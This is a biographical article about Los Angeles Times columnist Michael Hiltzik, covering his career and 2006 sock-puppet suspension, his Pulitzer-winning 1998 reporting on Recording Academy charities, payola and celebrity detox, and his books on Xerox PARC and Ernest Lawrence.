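# Michael Hiltzik: career, Pulitzer Prize, books and columns on technology and AI

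## Hiltzik's career as reporter, foreign correspondent and columnist

Michael Hiltzik, an American journalist born in New York City in 1952, joined the Los Angeles Times in 1981 and writes its business column. He has written eight books, several of them histories of technology and industry, and shared a Pulitzer Prize in 1999 for an investigation of the music business. People read him mainly for the column, in which he typically takes a claim made by a company, politician or lobby, checks it against the documents behind it, and says bluntly whether it is true.

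Hiltzik wrote more than 150 columns in 2023, according to the Hillman Foundation's *Columns by Michael Hiltzik*, the citation for a prize he won in 2024. Few columnists write as many. Admirers and critics agree that he writes to win an argument, but they disagree about whether he is fair to the other side. Critics still hold a 2006 suspension against him.

### From Buffalo to Moscow

Hiltzik earned a bachelor's degree at Colgate University and a master's at Columbia University's Graduate School of Journalism, where Melvin Mencher was his mentor. Decades later, in an interview that accompanies the Hillman Foundation's *Michael Hiltzik, “the people’s business writer,” wins June Sidney*, he said that he still sometimes looks at a blank screen and wonders, "How would Mel do it?" He also named George Orwell as an influence, more for his columns and essays of 1939 to 1950 than for his novels. He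 keeps a 1,400-page edition of those columns and essays within reach.

Hiltzik's first newspaper was the Buffalo Courier-Express, where he worked from 1974 to 1978. He worked at the Providence Journal-Bulletin in Rhode Island from 1979 to 1981, then joined the Los Angeles Times as a financial writer. From 1982 to 1988 he was the paper's financial correspondent in New York. He shared an honorable mention for "Takeovers" in the 1985 Gerald Loeb Awards, the main American prizes for business journalism.

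In 1988 he left financial reporting to become bureau chief in Nairobi, and he covered East Africa for five years. The Overseas Press Club, an association of American foreign correspondents, cited his reporting from the region. The posting also led to his first book, *A Death in Kenya* (1991), about the murder of Julie Ward.

Hiltzik's next posting, to Moscow, began in 1993. On 6 December of that year, Calvin Sims reported in The New York Times that the Los Angeles Times had recalled Hiltzik, whom Sims called well regarded, for reading his colleagues' email. According to Virginia Shea's *Netiquette*, a guide to online manners, the colleagues grew suspicious when system records showed someone opening their mail while they were away from the computer. They planted false information in messages from another bureau, and Hiltzik later asked about it. The paper moved him to a job in Los Angeles.

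There he returned to business and technology, as a writer and for a time as an editor. Much of this was beat reporting, the sustained coverage of one subject or industry by an assigned reporter. Biographical accounts list him as a Pulitzer finalist twice in 1996, once for reporting on health care in California and once for reporting on Disney's merger with the television network ABC. Neither the newspaper's own biography of him nor the Hillman Foundation's includes these, so they are less well supported than his other honours. The 1999 Pulitzer, which he shared with his colleague Chuck Philips, is beyond doubt. It was for beat reporting, although the Hillman Foundation wrongly lists it as breaking news.

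### The Golden State column

By 2003 Hiltzik was writing a business column called Golden State. The change of job affects how to read his later work, because a news reporter describes what happened and what the parties say about it without giving his own verdict. Hiltzik writes a reported column, which argues his own view but bases it on interviews, documents and data. He may say that a company is misleading its customers, but he should give enough evidence that readers who reject his conclusion can still check the facts and use them.

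Hiltzik was new to writing columns in 2003. On 17 April he wrote about the tobacco industry's response to advertisements attacking it. On 23 October, in "Safeway's Merger Loss Eclipses Labor Woes", he compared the supermarket chain's labor troubles with the larger cost of a merger. In another column he criticized a 20-year-old stock picker who, its headline suggested, overrated his own talent.

Those columns were part of the collection that won him the 2004 Gerald Loeb Award for commentary. The judges called the work "smart, angry and sometimes laugh-out-loud funny" and praised "a real sense of being on the reader's side", according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Times Columnist Wins Loeb Award*. It is his only Loeb Award, though some biographies credit him with two; in 1985 he received an honorable mention.

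### The false names of 2006

By October 2005 Hiltzik was also writing a blog on the newspaper's website, under the same Golden State title. Talking Biz News' *Q&A with LA Times biz columnist Hiltzik* (2006) summarised an interview in which he explained the blog's purpose to Robert Niles. A column topic needed "a certain heft", he said, and he used the blog for the many things that were worth three or four paragraphs but not 1,000 words. Nobody edited the blog, and readers could comment on it. The paper suspended it on 20 April 2006, two days after the summary appeared.

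Patrick Frey, a Los Angeles prosecutor who ran a conservative blog called Patterico's Pontifications and often criticised the Times, brought this about. He had noticed commenters who defended Hiltzik and attacked Hiltzik's opponents, including Frey. Reuters reported that he compared the internet addresses behind the comments and found matches between Hiltzik and at least two supposed readers, "Mikekoshi" and "Nofanofcablecos". Blog software records an address with each comment, so a blog's owner can see when two names post from the same connection.

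An address match is suggestive but not conclusive, because people in one office may share a connection. Frey's second piece of evidence came from a web search for the two names together, which led to an old mailing list for sumo wrestling fans. One message there gave Hiltzik's full name, his title at the Los Angeles Times and his work telephone number, and the National Review pointed out at the time that it was signed "Mikekoshi".

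Hiltzik first responded by mocking the complaint. He called it "amusing" and wrote that Frey could not explain why posting under a pseudonym was deceptive, "given the abundance of pseudonyms and anonymity on his own blog". Frey had a good answer. He wrote that he had no quarrel with pseudonyms and had defended other people's right to use them. He objected, in *Hiltzik’s Blog Suspension Should Not End the L.A. Times’s Interactivity with Readers*, that Hiltzik and his invented readers "praised and defended each other as though they were different people". Such invented supporters, usually called sock puppets, mislead readers about how many people agree with the columnist, which a pseudonym used for safety does not do. Hiltzik's reply did not address this point.

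On Thursday 20 April, after Hiltzik had admitted posting under names other than his own, the paper suspended his blog and began an inquiry. At the end of the following week, it discontinued both the blog and the column in an editor's note, reproduced in Talking Biz News' *LA Times biz columnist suspended, reassigned* (2006). According to the note, he had used pseudonyms for a single comment on his own blog and multiple comments elsewhere on the web. The comments dealt with his column and other matters involving the newspaper. The editors found no ethical violation in the printed column and no inaccurate reporting in his online posts. They punished him for the deception, under a rule that staff must not misrepresent themselves or conceal their connection to the paper.

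The editors rejected some commentators' suggestion that the web raised new ethical questions for newspapers, writing that "the Web doesn't change the rules for Times journalists". An internal memo to staff, quoted at length in Goulding's *Hiltzik Suspended, Golden State Discontinued*, said that Hiltzik would be suspended without pay and then move to another job. It also called killing a column "a serious step".

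The penalty was harsher than Frey, Hiltzik's chief accuser, had wanted. Frey thought losing the blog was punishment enough, and he worried that the Times would now stop talking to its readers online. He was less forgiving about the conduct itself. In *Editor and Publisher Misses the Point on Hiltzik*, posted on 26 April, Frey (2006) scolded a trade magazine for playing down the self-promotion, which he considered the whole offence, and reminded his readers of the Moscow e-mails. John Robinson, who edited the Greensboro News & Record and had made it a leader in newspaper blogging, was milder, telling The New York Times that the postings were a "dumb thing to do". Talking Biz News used his remark in the headline of *LA Times' biz columnist did a "dumb thing"* (2006).

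### Back on the business page

After the suspension Hiltzik worked briefly in the Sports section, and by the end of 2007 he was a business reporter again. The business editor, Sallie Hofmeister, announced the return of his column in a memo of 19 December 2008, with the first column due on 5 January 2009. Some accounts date its return to December 2009, about a year after the memo. According to Talking Biz News' *Hiltzik gets business section column back at LA Times* (2008), Hofmeister justified the decision by his output that year. He had written 25 front-page stories, on subjects from the record of hedge funds in Hollywood to the failings of American health insurance, and had helped anchor coverage of the federal bank bailout.

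Some readers wrote in to ask why the paper had reversed its 2006 decision to end the column. Russ Stanton, who had been business editor when the column ended, was by then editor of the whole newspaper. He replied in the Los Angeles Times' *Readers have questions about columnist’s return* (2008) that Hiltzik "has earned the right to return as a columnist". Stanton was judging the two years of work Hiltzik had since done under his own name, and nobody at the paper suggested that the original decision had been wrong.

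In one of his early new columns, Hiltzik argued that the government had in effect already nationalised the failing banks, while politicians were still debating whether to do so. He calculated that the money the Treasury had just put in would almost have bought all of Bank of America's common stock twice over and Citigroup's three times. The real failure, he argued, was that the government had not used the control it had paid for, since it had sacked no managers and had not required the banks to lend. The Columbia Journalism Review praised the column for making a complicated subject simple. His conclusion is more open to dispute than his arithmetic, because the price of a bank's shares in a panic is a poor guide to what it would cost to take on its debts as well.

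In a 2019 interview with the Hillman Foundation, Hiltzik said he found many leads on Twitter, where he chose to follow people who shared studies and papers. He also checked the daily list of reports from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, and said other reporters almost always overlook it. He advised young reporters to distrust press releases and look for people with a reason to contradict them, such as labour think tanks, consumer advocates and short-sellers, who profit when a company's shares fall.

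He gave the interview because he had won the Sidney, a monthly award from the foundation, in June 2019 for columns published in May. In one, he cited a Congressional Research Service analysis to argue that the Trump tax cuts had neither created jobs nor raised wages. In another, he attacked a plan to change how the government adjusts the poverty line for inflation. Lindsay Beyerstein, who judged the award, admired his ability to break news in a daily column.

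Hiltzik is open about his politics, as the same interview shows. The economists he named as influences included Brad DeLong, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, all known for work on inequality, and Dean Baker, a critic of free-market orthodoxy. He called right-to-work laws, which let employees in a unionised workplace decline to pay the union, "instruments of economic slavery", and did not give the employer's case for them. The foundation that honoured him is named after a union leader, Sidney Hillman, so its praise comes from people who share much of his outlook.

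Hiltzik's column covers a wide range of subjects. In the spring of 2025, his Los Angeles Times staff page listed columns on what tariffs would do to Boeing, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s claims about autism and vaccines, and the Trump administration's decision to record 6,300 living people as dead in the Social Security system. He has written about Social Security, the federal pension programme, for two decades, including in one of his books. In a column listed on 13 April 2026 by RealClearMarkets, a site that collects economic commentary, he criticised the administration for opening 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that employers run, to cryptocurrency and private equity. He argued that employers had good reasons to keep such investments out. He has also written regularly about artificial intelligence since 2022.

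Hiltzik's column appears in print on Sundays and Wednesdays, according to the staff page. Other newspapers also carry it. On 12 August 2026, the Miami Herald ran a column about fears that the administration's purchases of shares in private companies amount to "crony capitalism". Hiltzik was then 73 and had been at the Los Angeles Times for about 45 years.

### Arguments over COVID

Hiltzik's writing on the pandemic has drawn more anger than his work on any other subject. On 10 January 2022 he published a column under the headline "Mocking anti-vaxxers' COVID deaths is ghoulish, yes — but may be necessary". He wrote that "mockery is not necessarily the wrong reaction" to people who had ridiculed the measures against the disease, urged others to do the same, and then died of it.

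Zach Stafford answered Hiltzik at MSNBC a week later, under the headline "Unvaccinated people dying of Covid doesn't warrant your gloating". Hiltzik, who granted at the outset that the practice was ghoulish, was writing about public campaigners whose example may have led to other people's deaths. Stafford's headline covers anyone who died without the vaccine, a far larger group that includes many people who had persuaded nobody to refuse it. Hiltzik's narrower target makes his position easier to defend, but public mockery seldom stays limited to the people it was meant for. His case also depends on the claim that ridiculing the dead will move the living towards the vaccine, and it could as easily harden them against it.

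His columns on the virus's origin have divided readers along similar lines. Hiltzik has repeatedly attacked the theory that it escaped from a laboratory in China. The Hillman Foundation gave him its 2024 prize for opinion and analysis, citing in particular his criticism of that theory and his work on anti-vaccine propaganda as part of a year spent tracing disinformation to its sources. Less than a year later, the law professor Jonathan Turley (2025), in *L.A. Times Columnist Renews Attacks on the Lab-Leak Theory*, described the same work as an example of a campaign to silence dissenting scientists. He pointed out that the FBI considers a laboratory leak the most likely origin.

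The FBI's view counts against any columnist who treats the theory as not worth discussing. It does not show that Hiltzik silenced anyone, because arguing in print that scientists are wrong is an ordinary part of a columnist's job. He has not softened his position, and in a column carried by the Miami Herald on 30 July 2026 he accused Senate Republicans of trying to smear Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease scientist during the pandemic.

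## The music-industry investigation that won the 1999 Pulitzer Prize

Hiltzik won his Pulitzer as a news reporter, before he had a column. In 1998 he and Chuck Philips, who had covered music for the Los Angeles Times since 1990, wrote a series about misconduct in the music business. They looked into the charities of the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, and into payola, the practice of paying radio stations to play records without telling listeners. They also investigated doctors who treated celebrities for drug addiction in luxury hotels.

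The Pulitzer Prizes website reprints the ten winning articles with their bylines. Seven carry both Hiltzik's and Philips's names, including all four about the Academy. Philips alone wrote two of the three articles on payola and one of the three on the hotel treatments. He also knew the industry better, having won a George Polk Award in 1996 for his coverage of it. Hiltzik had spent most of his career in financial reporting, and the charity investigation involved reading a lot of accounts, but the bylines don't show who did which part of the joint work.

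### The Recording Academy's charities

C. Michael Greene, a former saxophonist from Atlanta, had run the Academy since 1988 and turned the Grammys into a worldwide television event. He often described charity as central to the Academy's purpose. Its best-known charity, MusiCares, made emergency grants to musicians who were ill, poor or out of work. Each musician could receive up to $2,000 a year and $6,000 in a lifetime.

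Greene told the reporters that "a few thousand people" a year received this help. Philips and Hiltzik checked his description against the charity's tax return and internal documents. From its founding in 1992 to November 1997, MusiCares had helped 524 people. It had taken in more than $6.5 million and paid out $627,000 in grants, less than 10% of what it took in.

According to the accounts for 1995–96, MusiCares received $1.72 million that year and gave $148,341 to 102 people. It spent about $978,000 on its own expenses, including nearly half a million on a single fund-raising dinner, and added $393,720 to savings that already stood at $2 million. The reporters did not itemise the remaining $200,000 or so.

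| Period | Income | Paid out in grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 to November 1997 | over $6.5 million | $627,000 | under 10% |
| 1995–96 | $1.72 million | $148,341 | 8.6% |
| 1996–97 | $1.73 million | $204,655 | 11.8% |
| 1998 | $2.3 million | $235,000 | 10.2% |

Salon (2000) published the 1998 figures two years after the first article. The charity had more money by then, but the share it gave away had barely changed.

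The reporters cited Better Business Bureau guidelines recommending that charities spend at least 60% to 70% of their revenue on programmes. The comparison is slightly unfair to MusiCares, because programmes can include more than cash grants, and the charity also referred addicts to treatment. But even if all of the missing $200,000 went on such work, the share for 1995–96 would rise only to about 20%.

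Greene answered that MusiCares would have paid out more if more people had asked, and that well-known musicians were often too proud or too worried about their privacy to ask. A spokesman said the charity was saving to build a home for poor and homeless musicians, but admitted that it had no plans, site or cost estimate. After the first article appeared, the Academy told other news organisations that the reporters had misread the accounts by ignoring a health insurance programme and the planned home. But the Los Angeles Times' *More Questions Are Raised About Grammy Finances* (1998) reported that Greene had already told the reporters he had not been able to say for two years that a national insurance programme existed.

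The singer Bonnie Raitt, whom the industry could not easily dismiss, had lent her name to the charity's 1992 dinner and later asked how it spent its money. Her manager, Jeffrey Hersh, told the reporters that Greene took nearly a year to send her any documents. Hersh called the gap between what MusiCares raised and what it paid out "reprehensible".

In March 1998 Philips and Hiltzik turned to a second charity, the NARAS Foundation, which paid for music education and concerts. (NARAS is short for the Academy's formal name.) The Academy charged the foundation an 18% fee for using the Grammy name and logo. In 1994–95 it gave the foundation $86,922 and billed it $319,555 for the fee and Grammy tickets, which left the Academy more than $232,000 ahead. John Hazard, the Academy's lawyer, said such arrangements were "common" but declined to name another client that had one. Of the years the reporters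 published, 1994–95 was the most embarrassing. In 1996–97 the Academy gave the foundation far more than it charged for the trademark, about $2.17 million compared with $553,248, though the fee still surprised donors.

The last of the four articles, published in September, was about Greene's pay. A $707,810 bonus had brought it to $1.5 million for the year, apparently more than the head of any other American nonprofit received. The organisation behind the Oscars, which had more than twice the Academy's assets, paid its top executive $200,000. The Academy's executive committee replied that the trustees were "delighted" with Greene's performance.

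### Payola and the duty to disclose

American law allows a radio station to take money, or anything else of value, for playing a song only if the station tells its listeners. Playing the song is then a legal form of advertising. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, applied the same rule in a later case against Univision Radio, objecting that stations had allegedly taken a record label's money without the disclosures that the Communications Act requires.

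Proving payola therefore requires proving an exchange. Stations play records and do business with record companies all the time, and they can nearly always say they would have played the song anyway.

Philips's article of 5 June 1998 described alleged cash payments to the programme directors of radio stations. According to people close to the investigation, Fonovisa, the leading independent label in Latin music, wrote cheques to an independent promoter, who passed cash to couriers. The couriers took as much as $10,000 a month to the programme directors. Fonovisa's parent company, Televisa, had already found the payments in an audit and reported them to the Justice Department, and it acknowledged an "apparent violation of applicable laws". The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that federal prosecutors brought charges in July 1999 and that two defendants were expected to plead guilty.

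Philips's article of 5 November covered charity concerts, a practice that was harder to classify. About 200 stations staged them once or twice a year, and band managers said that stations refused to play a band's new record unless the band performed free. The proceeds generally went to charity, while the station gained listeners and advertising. Tom Ross, an agent whose clients included Eric Clapton, called it "a subtle new form of payola". Most of the dozen or more executives and managers Philips interviewed would not give their names because they feared stations would punish their artists. KROQ in Los Angeles and Z-100 in New York, the two most powerful rock stations in the country, denied trading airplay for appearances. Philips could not get the airplay data that might have tested the managers' claims.

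Six weeks later he and Hiltzik had the data for one song. Chancellor Media, a chain of 463 stations, had charged A&M Records $237,000 to promote "On a Day Like Today" by Bryan Adams with commercials and contests on ten stations. Adams, who usually earned about $100,000 a concert, also agreed to appear free at charity shows that four of Chancellor's stations were sponsoring. By early December most stations in the country had dropped the song. In the seven days from 3 December those four stations played it 68 times, an average of 17 times each. The other 182 stations in the survey played it 13 times in total.

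John Madison, a senior Chancellor executive, replied that the company sold marketing and never guaranteed airplay. He said the four stations would have played the song anyway and were still playing it because Adams was about to appear at their concerts. This was a reasonable explanation of the numbers, but it did not help him much legally, since a free appearance by a star is itself something of value. The reporters had a more explicit document from another company, Emmis Communications. Its Chicago station Q101 had offered a package in which $3,500 bought "30 guaranteed spins the first week". Emmis's chairman, Jeff Smulyan, said the station made the offer only for songs it had already decided to play.

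By March 1999 the FCC was reviewing the Adams campaign, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999). In a 2000 order, the FCC found that AMFM, a Chancellor subsidiary, had broadcast the song in return for Adams's agreement to appear at a station's concert, without making the required announcement. This unusual finding confirmed the reporters' central claim. The Honolulu Advertiser observed in 2007 that payola is difficult to prove and that the FCC had previously acted against it in 2000.

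The practice continued after the order. In July 2026 the FCC (2026) announced a settlement with iHeartMedia, the largest owner of American radio stations, after investigating whether it had complied with the payola rules. The announcement described "showola", in which stations press artists to perform for little or no pay in return for better airtime, in terms similar to those Philips had used 28 years earlier.

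### Detox at the Peninsula Hotel

The articles on addiction treatment began on 27 September 1998. Since the mid-1980s a small group of doctors had been weaning celebrities off drugs in the best hotels in Los Angeles. Patients stayed in a hotel room with nurses on duty around the clock and took medicines for about a week to ease withdrawal. This kept the treatment private and let them avoid a clinic, but they could also receive visitors, order drinks and leave.

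David Kipper, a Beverly Hills internist whose office faced the back entrance of the Peninsula Hotel, was the main subject. He first told the reporters he had carried out 100 such treatments there in two years, then reduced the number to 40 in a letter. He charged $10,000 to $19,000 a week, excluding the room. The Betty Ford Center charged $12,100 for 28 days of rehabilitation, excluding detox.

A rock star whom Kipper had treated for heroin addiction spoke to Philips and Hiltzik on condition of anonymity. Someone had seen him ordering whiskey at the hotel bar during the treatment, and he said he could get at the opiates in his room whenever he liked. The reporters read his contract, which set a price of $38,360 for 14 days. Kipper eventually billed him about $90,000, according to their sources, and the musician was soon back on heroin.

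Much of the most damaging evidence came from Kipper himself. California allowed treatment for narcotic addiction only in hospitals and approved facilities. Kipper also used buprenorphine, a synthetic opiate that American doctors could then give addicts only for pain or in clinical trials. "I would bet it's not completely legal," he said of the programme, though he called it a grey area and insisted that it worked. He said he recorded the drug on patients' charts as pain relief. He first claimed that 70% of his patients went a year without relapse, but later defined success as staying in a treatment centre for one month after leaving his care, which is far easier to achieve. Norman Hoffmann of Brown University, who had studied 15,000 addiction patients, did not believe the 70% figure.

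The reporters also included Kipper's side. They interviewed Karen Rosenthal, a businesswoman addicted to painkillers, who said she had stayed off drugs for 18 months after his treatment and would probably have died without it. They noted that European doctors already used buprenorphine for heroin addiction, so the legal case against Kipper was stronger than the medical case against the drug. The hotel's managers said Kipper had never told them what he was doing, but he said their security staff knew about every patient.

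By 23 October the state medical board was investigating, according to the reporters' sources. In a story he wrote alone, Philips reported that on 29 October Beverly Hills warned its hotels that allowing such treatment was illegal and ordered Kipper to stop.

### The prize for beat reporting

The Pulitzer board honoured Philips and Hiltzik for their reporting on "corruption in the entertainment industry". Its citation mentioned the return of payola, the unlawful drug treatment of rich celebrities, and what it called "a charity sham" that the Recording Academy had sponsored. "Sham" is harsher than what the reporters had proved, since the charity, MusiCares, did make grants and some of the money it withheld was in the bank.

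The award was for beat reporting and came with $5,000. According to the 1999 list from The Pulitzer Prizes, the breaking-news prize went to the staff of the Hartford Courant, although the Hillman Foundation credits it to Hiltzik.

Mark Saylor, the entertainment editor of the business section, oversaw the series, according to Kevin McCauley's obituary of him. In David Shaw's Los Angeles Times story on the prize, published on 13 April 1999, Saylor said the award was gratifying because it recognised "aggressive reporting on the hometown industry". He said the paper had long suffered from a "misperception" that it was soft on entertainment companies. Saylor was not a neutral judge of that, and one series cannot show how the paper had treated the film studios. But the reporters had challenged a local organisation, since the Academy had its headquarters in Santa Monica, and they had done so in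 the week of the Grammys.

### Why Greene left

Greene resigned from the Academy on 27 April 2002, four years after the first article and three years after the prize. His trustees had supported him for much of that time, though some accounts of the series credit it with removing him.

One trustee, William Ivey, called for a review within days of the first article. Greene withdrew an album of his own songs, for which he had negotiated a $250,000 contract with a label whose acts were being considered for the Grammy broadcast. The Academy hired the accountants Deloitte & Touche to look into the paper's findings, although the firm was already its auditor and, according to Academy sources, had suggested the 18% fee. In May 1998 the trustees voted unanimously to extend Greene's contract by two years. He was still in charge when Salon returned to the subject in February 2000.

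Greene's position changed after the Academy's head of human resources, Jill Marie Geimer, accused him of battery and sexual harassment. On 25 July 2001 the Academy's chairman, Garth Fundis, received a letter from Geimer's lawyer, Gloria Allred, who was about to sue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Behind the Music Shake-Up*. Greene denied the allegations. That October Geimer's lawyers produced e-mails from Greene, supporting affidavits, and details about at least two other women whom he had allegedly harassed and forced out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials to Urge Settlement Involving Grammy’s Greene*.

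Geimer settled for $650,000. Academy sources told the Los Angeles Times that Greene was to pay nearly half and an insurer most of the rest (*Grammy's Chief Denies Allegations*). Stereophile's *Grammy Prez Quits* reported that the Academy also hired a private investigator, Jack Palladino. Fundis called an emergency meeting to hear the findings, and Greene resigned at the meeting with a severance deal of up to $8 million.

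Reports at the time treated the harassment allegations as the cause of Greene's resignation. Pollstar's *Greene Resigns From Grammys* said the meeting was held to discuss the investigation. Mix, carrying a report from Variety, wrote that many trustees saw the Geimer settlement as the last straw and that few, if any, of Greene's preferred candidates had won the latest trustee elections. It mentioned the spending at MusiCares only as an earlier criticism. In January 2003, the Los Angeles Times' *New era begins for Grammys* linked the resignation only to the harassment review. The newspaper's *Former Recording Academy chief Mike Greene accused of sexual assault and battery* (2023) named mismanagement at MusiCares as a second cause.

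In the official explanations, Greene cited "philosophical differences" with the board, and Fundis said that the investigation had found no sexual harassment but did not explain why Greene was leaving.

The series may still have weakened Greene. In their first article, Philips and Hiltzik had reported that the Academy had settled two harassment and discrimination claims, and that former employees accused Greene himself. An internal inquiry had cleared him the year before, and in 1998 the trustees took no further action. Geimer's complaint finally got the board's full attention, according to HITS Daily Double's *GREENES GONE AS NARAS CHIEF*, which credited Philips with breaking the news of the resignation.

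## Hiltzik's books on technology, industry and government

Hiltzik's second book, *Dealers of Lightning*, came out on 1 April 1999, less than two weeks before he won the Pulitzer. It is a history of the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), the California laboratory where the copier company Xerox developed much of the modern personal computer. Four of his eight books are about technical projects on this scale and the people who paid for them. The others are about a murder, Social Security, the New Deal and the history of California.

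### What Xerox PARC built

Xerox opened PARC in 1970 because it wanted to be more than a supplier of copiers, according to the Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC*. Its task was to create "the Office of the Future". Xerox's chairman had already promised Wall Street "the architecture of information". According to a legend retold in IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future*, he then told his head of research to start a lab and find out what he had meant.

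Robert Taylor recruited the computer scientists. He had trained in psychology and funded the beginnings of the internet at ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. At a time when dozens of researchers typically shared one room-sized computer, Taylor thought of the computer as a means of communication. By 1973 a team led by Chuck Thacker had built the Alto, which fitted under a desk, according to the Kirkus review of *Dealers of Lightning*.

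The Alto had a graphical interface, with overlapping windows and a mouse for pointing at things on the screen, while other computers showed only text. Douglas Engelbart invented the mouse at the nearby Stanford Research Institute, though reviewers often credit PARC with it. PARC also developed the laser printer and Ethernet, which connects the computers in a building so they can exchange data.

Hiltzik set out to show that the popular account of what happened next was wrong, or at least much too simple. In that account, Xerox's executives could think only like copier salesmen. They sold the laser printer and let Apple, Microsoft and others take everything else, along with many of PARC's best people.

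### Why Xerox could not sell the rest

Hiltzik first points out that the laser printer alone earned Xerox billions of dollars. Salon's *The king of computer labs* (1999) put this at several orders of magnitude more than Xerox had invested, but a return of at least a hundredfold is hard to believe. The Dutch trade magazine Computable cited a more modest claim from the same book, that the printer repaid the investment in PARC several times over, which would still make the laboratory a good investment.

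The printer's success also helps explain why the other inventions did worse. A laser printer is essentially a copier in which a laser draws the image, so it suited Xerox's technology and customers. Computers did not fit Xerox's business of leasing big copiers and charging for each page. Apple was small enough to bet everything on one idea, but Xerox had 125,000 employees, and Hiltzik argues that it could not have retrained most of its sales force to sell computers without great expense and upheaval.

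Xerox also struggled that decade. The patent on the light-sensitive surface central to its copiers expired, IBM and Japanese firms entered the market, and a computer company Xerox had bought was an expensive failure. Its East Coast executives had little in common with their California researchers, who in 1972 let Rolling Stone portray them as "computer bums". MIT Technology Review's *Unbottled Lightning* (1999) repeats Hiltzik's story that a horrified personnel manager asked what Rolling Stone was and a secretary told him it was "some druggie magazine".

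Xerox eventually began selling a computer based on PARC's work, the Star, in 1981. A full installation with several terminals could cost $250,000, and IBM released its first personal computer within six months. Apple's experience with the Lisa supports Hiltzik's argument. Apple had none of Xerox's bureaucracy, yet its similar machine failed too, because of its high price and poor performance.

### The visit by Steve Jobs

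Many people know PARC only for the December 1979 visit by Steve Jobs and a group of Apple engineers. According to legend, Jobs saw the graphical interface, immediately understood what Xerox had missed, and took it for the Macintosh. Stanford University's *The Xerox PARC Visit* calls this story the closest thing in the history of computing to a Prometheus myth. Jobs first appears three-quarters of the way through *Dealers of Lightning*, but Hiltzik has since returned to the visit in his journalism.

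In *Inside the 1979 Silicon Valley demo*, a column for Apple's 50th birthday in April 2026, Hiltzik explained that Jobs got a look at PARC's technology by offering Xerox 100,000 Apple shares at $10.50 each before Apple went public. PARC first gave Apple a limited demonstration, mostly of things that were already public. When Jobs learned how much it had left out, he complained to Xerox headquarters, which ordered a second demonstration.

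The order divided the laboratory. Adele Goldberg, a developer of PARC's Smalltalk programming system, objected that Apple's engineers could understand what they saw and would use it. Her colleague Larry Tesler had almost given up on Xerox and was happy to show them everything. During the second demonstration, Jobs remarked that text should scroll smoothly instead of jumping line by line. Dan Ingalls made the change within seconds with a small edit to the code, though on other systems it might have taken hours.

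What Apple took away is harder to establish, partly because the witnesses contradict each other. Some former PARC scientists told Hiltzik they were no longer sure whether they had been in the room or had only heard about it. *The truth about Steve Jobs and Xerox PARC* (Hiltzik, 2011) notes that Apple already had its own graphical display but kept running into problems that PARC had solved. Bill Atkinson, the Apple programmer working on it, said that seeing a solution "empowered" him to invent a different one. So Apple did not simply copy PARC, but it benefited from knowing that the problems could be solved. Tesler joined Apple a few months later.

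### How far Hiltzik's defence of Xerox goes

Hiltzik's explanation is better than the popular story, but it does not clear Xerox's managers of blame. MIT Technology Review accepted that earlier writers had overlooked the company's troubles, but still called those troubles "hardly exculpatory". A company whose main patent is expiring has more reason than usual to look for a new product. A 2003 reader review on Slashdot made the opposing case that Xerox could have demanded large sums from Apple, IBM and Microsoft, or reached the mass market before them. Xerox later sued Apple over the display and lost.

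According to Publishers Weekly's *Dealers of Lightning* (1999), Hiltzik concedes that Xerox could have made better use of the inventions. He also praises its executives for sparing PARC the work of developing products, though that freedom presumably made the inventions harder to sell. *Books*, a page on his own website, repeats the old story that Xerox "was never able to grasp, and ultimately exploit" PARC's innovations. In the 2026 column he quoted Goldberg saying much the same, and did not disagree.

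Salon's reviewer considered the book definitive and found its account of office politics stupefying in places but necessary to the explanation. The reviewer also noted that Hiltzik had not said who should pay for open-ended research if companies could not profit from it, and suggested the government, which had already paid for Taylor's work at ARPA.

### Ernest Lawrence and the price of Big Science

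*Big Science* (2015) is about Ernest Lawrence, a physicist who took money from government, industry and other sources. He thought of the cyclotron at Berkeley in 1929. Physicists wanted to study the atomic nucleus by firing particles at it, but its electric charge repels any that are too slow. A cyclotron uses a magnet to keep protons moving in circles and gives them an electrical push on every lap, so that many small pushes add up to a high energy. The circles widen as the protons speed up, so higher energies required bigger magnets.

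The first cyclotron cost less than $100 and fit in Lawrence's palm. By 1938 he had one with a 220-ton magnet and its own building. Hiltzik argues that in building these machines, Lawrence created a new way of doing science. Large teams of physicists and engineers worked on equipment that no university could easily afford, and every discovery led to questions that they could answer only with a bigger machine.

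Lawrence was very good at raising the money. In the introduction, reprinted on Simon & Schuster's *Big Science* page, Hiltzik describes how Lawrence offered each patron what it wanted. He told biological research institutions about radioactive isotopes for attacking cancer, and industrialists about cheap atomic power. He offered foundations the prestige of supporting pure research, and in 1940 the Rockefeller Foundation gave him more than $1 million. Hiltzik doesn't consider this cynical, because Lawrence believed his promises and had achievements to back them up.

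He is less comfortable with what the money did to science. In 1941 Karl Compton, the president of MIT, was already complaining that running a laboratory took "more aggressive salesmanship than the scientific profession relishes". After the war the government remained the largest donor and continued to steer academic physics toward its military goals. Industry brought secrecy and fights over patents. In 1993, amid public doubts about the purpose of such projects, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas.

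The historian Catherine Westfall rejected much of this account in *Big Science*, a review for Physics Today (Westfall, 2015). She argued that the wartime radar and atomic bomb projects, rather than accelerators, had brought scientists, industry and the military together, and that Lawrence was not the most important scientist in the war. She agreed that nobody did more than he did to shape the system afterwards, but found so many errors and exaggerations that she could not recommend the book.

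Hiltzik's introduction is closer to her view than the book's subtitle, *Ernest Lawrence and the Invention that Launched the Military-Industrial Complex*. He writes there that radar and the bomb "ultimately validated" Big Science, but also that both depended on methods that were already its hallmarks. Their real disagreement is over this second claim. Berkeley had large teams before the war, so Lawrence came first, but that doesn't show that the wartime projects would have looked different without him. The urgency of the war is a simpler explanation for their size.

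The physicist David Wark liked the book much more. In his review, *'Big science' begins*, Wark (2016) called the subtitle unfortunate but said that Hiltzik doesn't really claim what it promises. He found only a few minor mistakes in the physics, such as putting cyclotrons in the Large Hadron Collider, which has none. He thought Hiltzik was too gloomy about the future of such research, since the model has spread to many fields beyond colliders. Wark also described a drawback of Lawrence's methods that had nothing to do with patrons. Lawrence's laboratory was so intent on building the next machine that it missed discoveries it could have made with the last one. For example, it failed to find artificial radioactivity because its detector switched off whenever the beam did.

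### Dams, railroads and the New Deal

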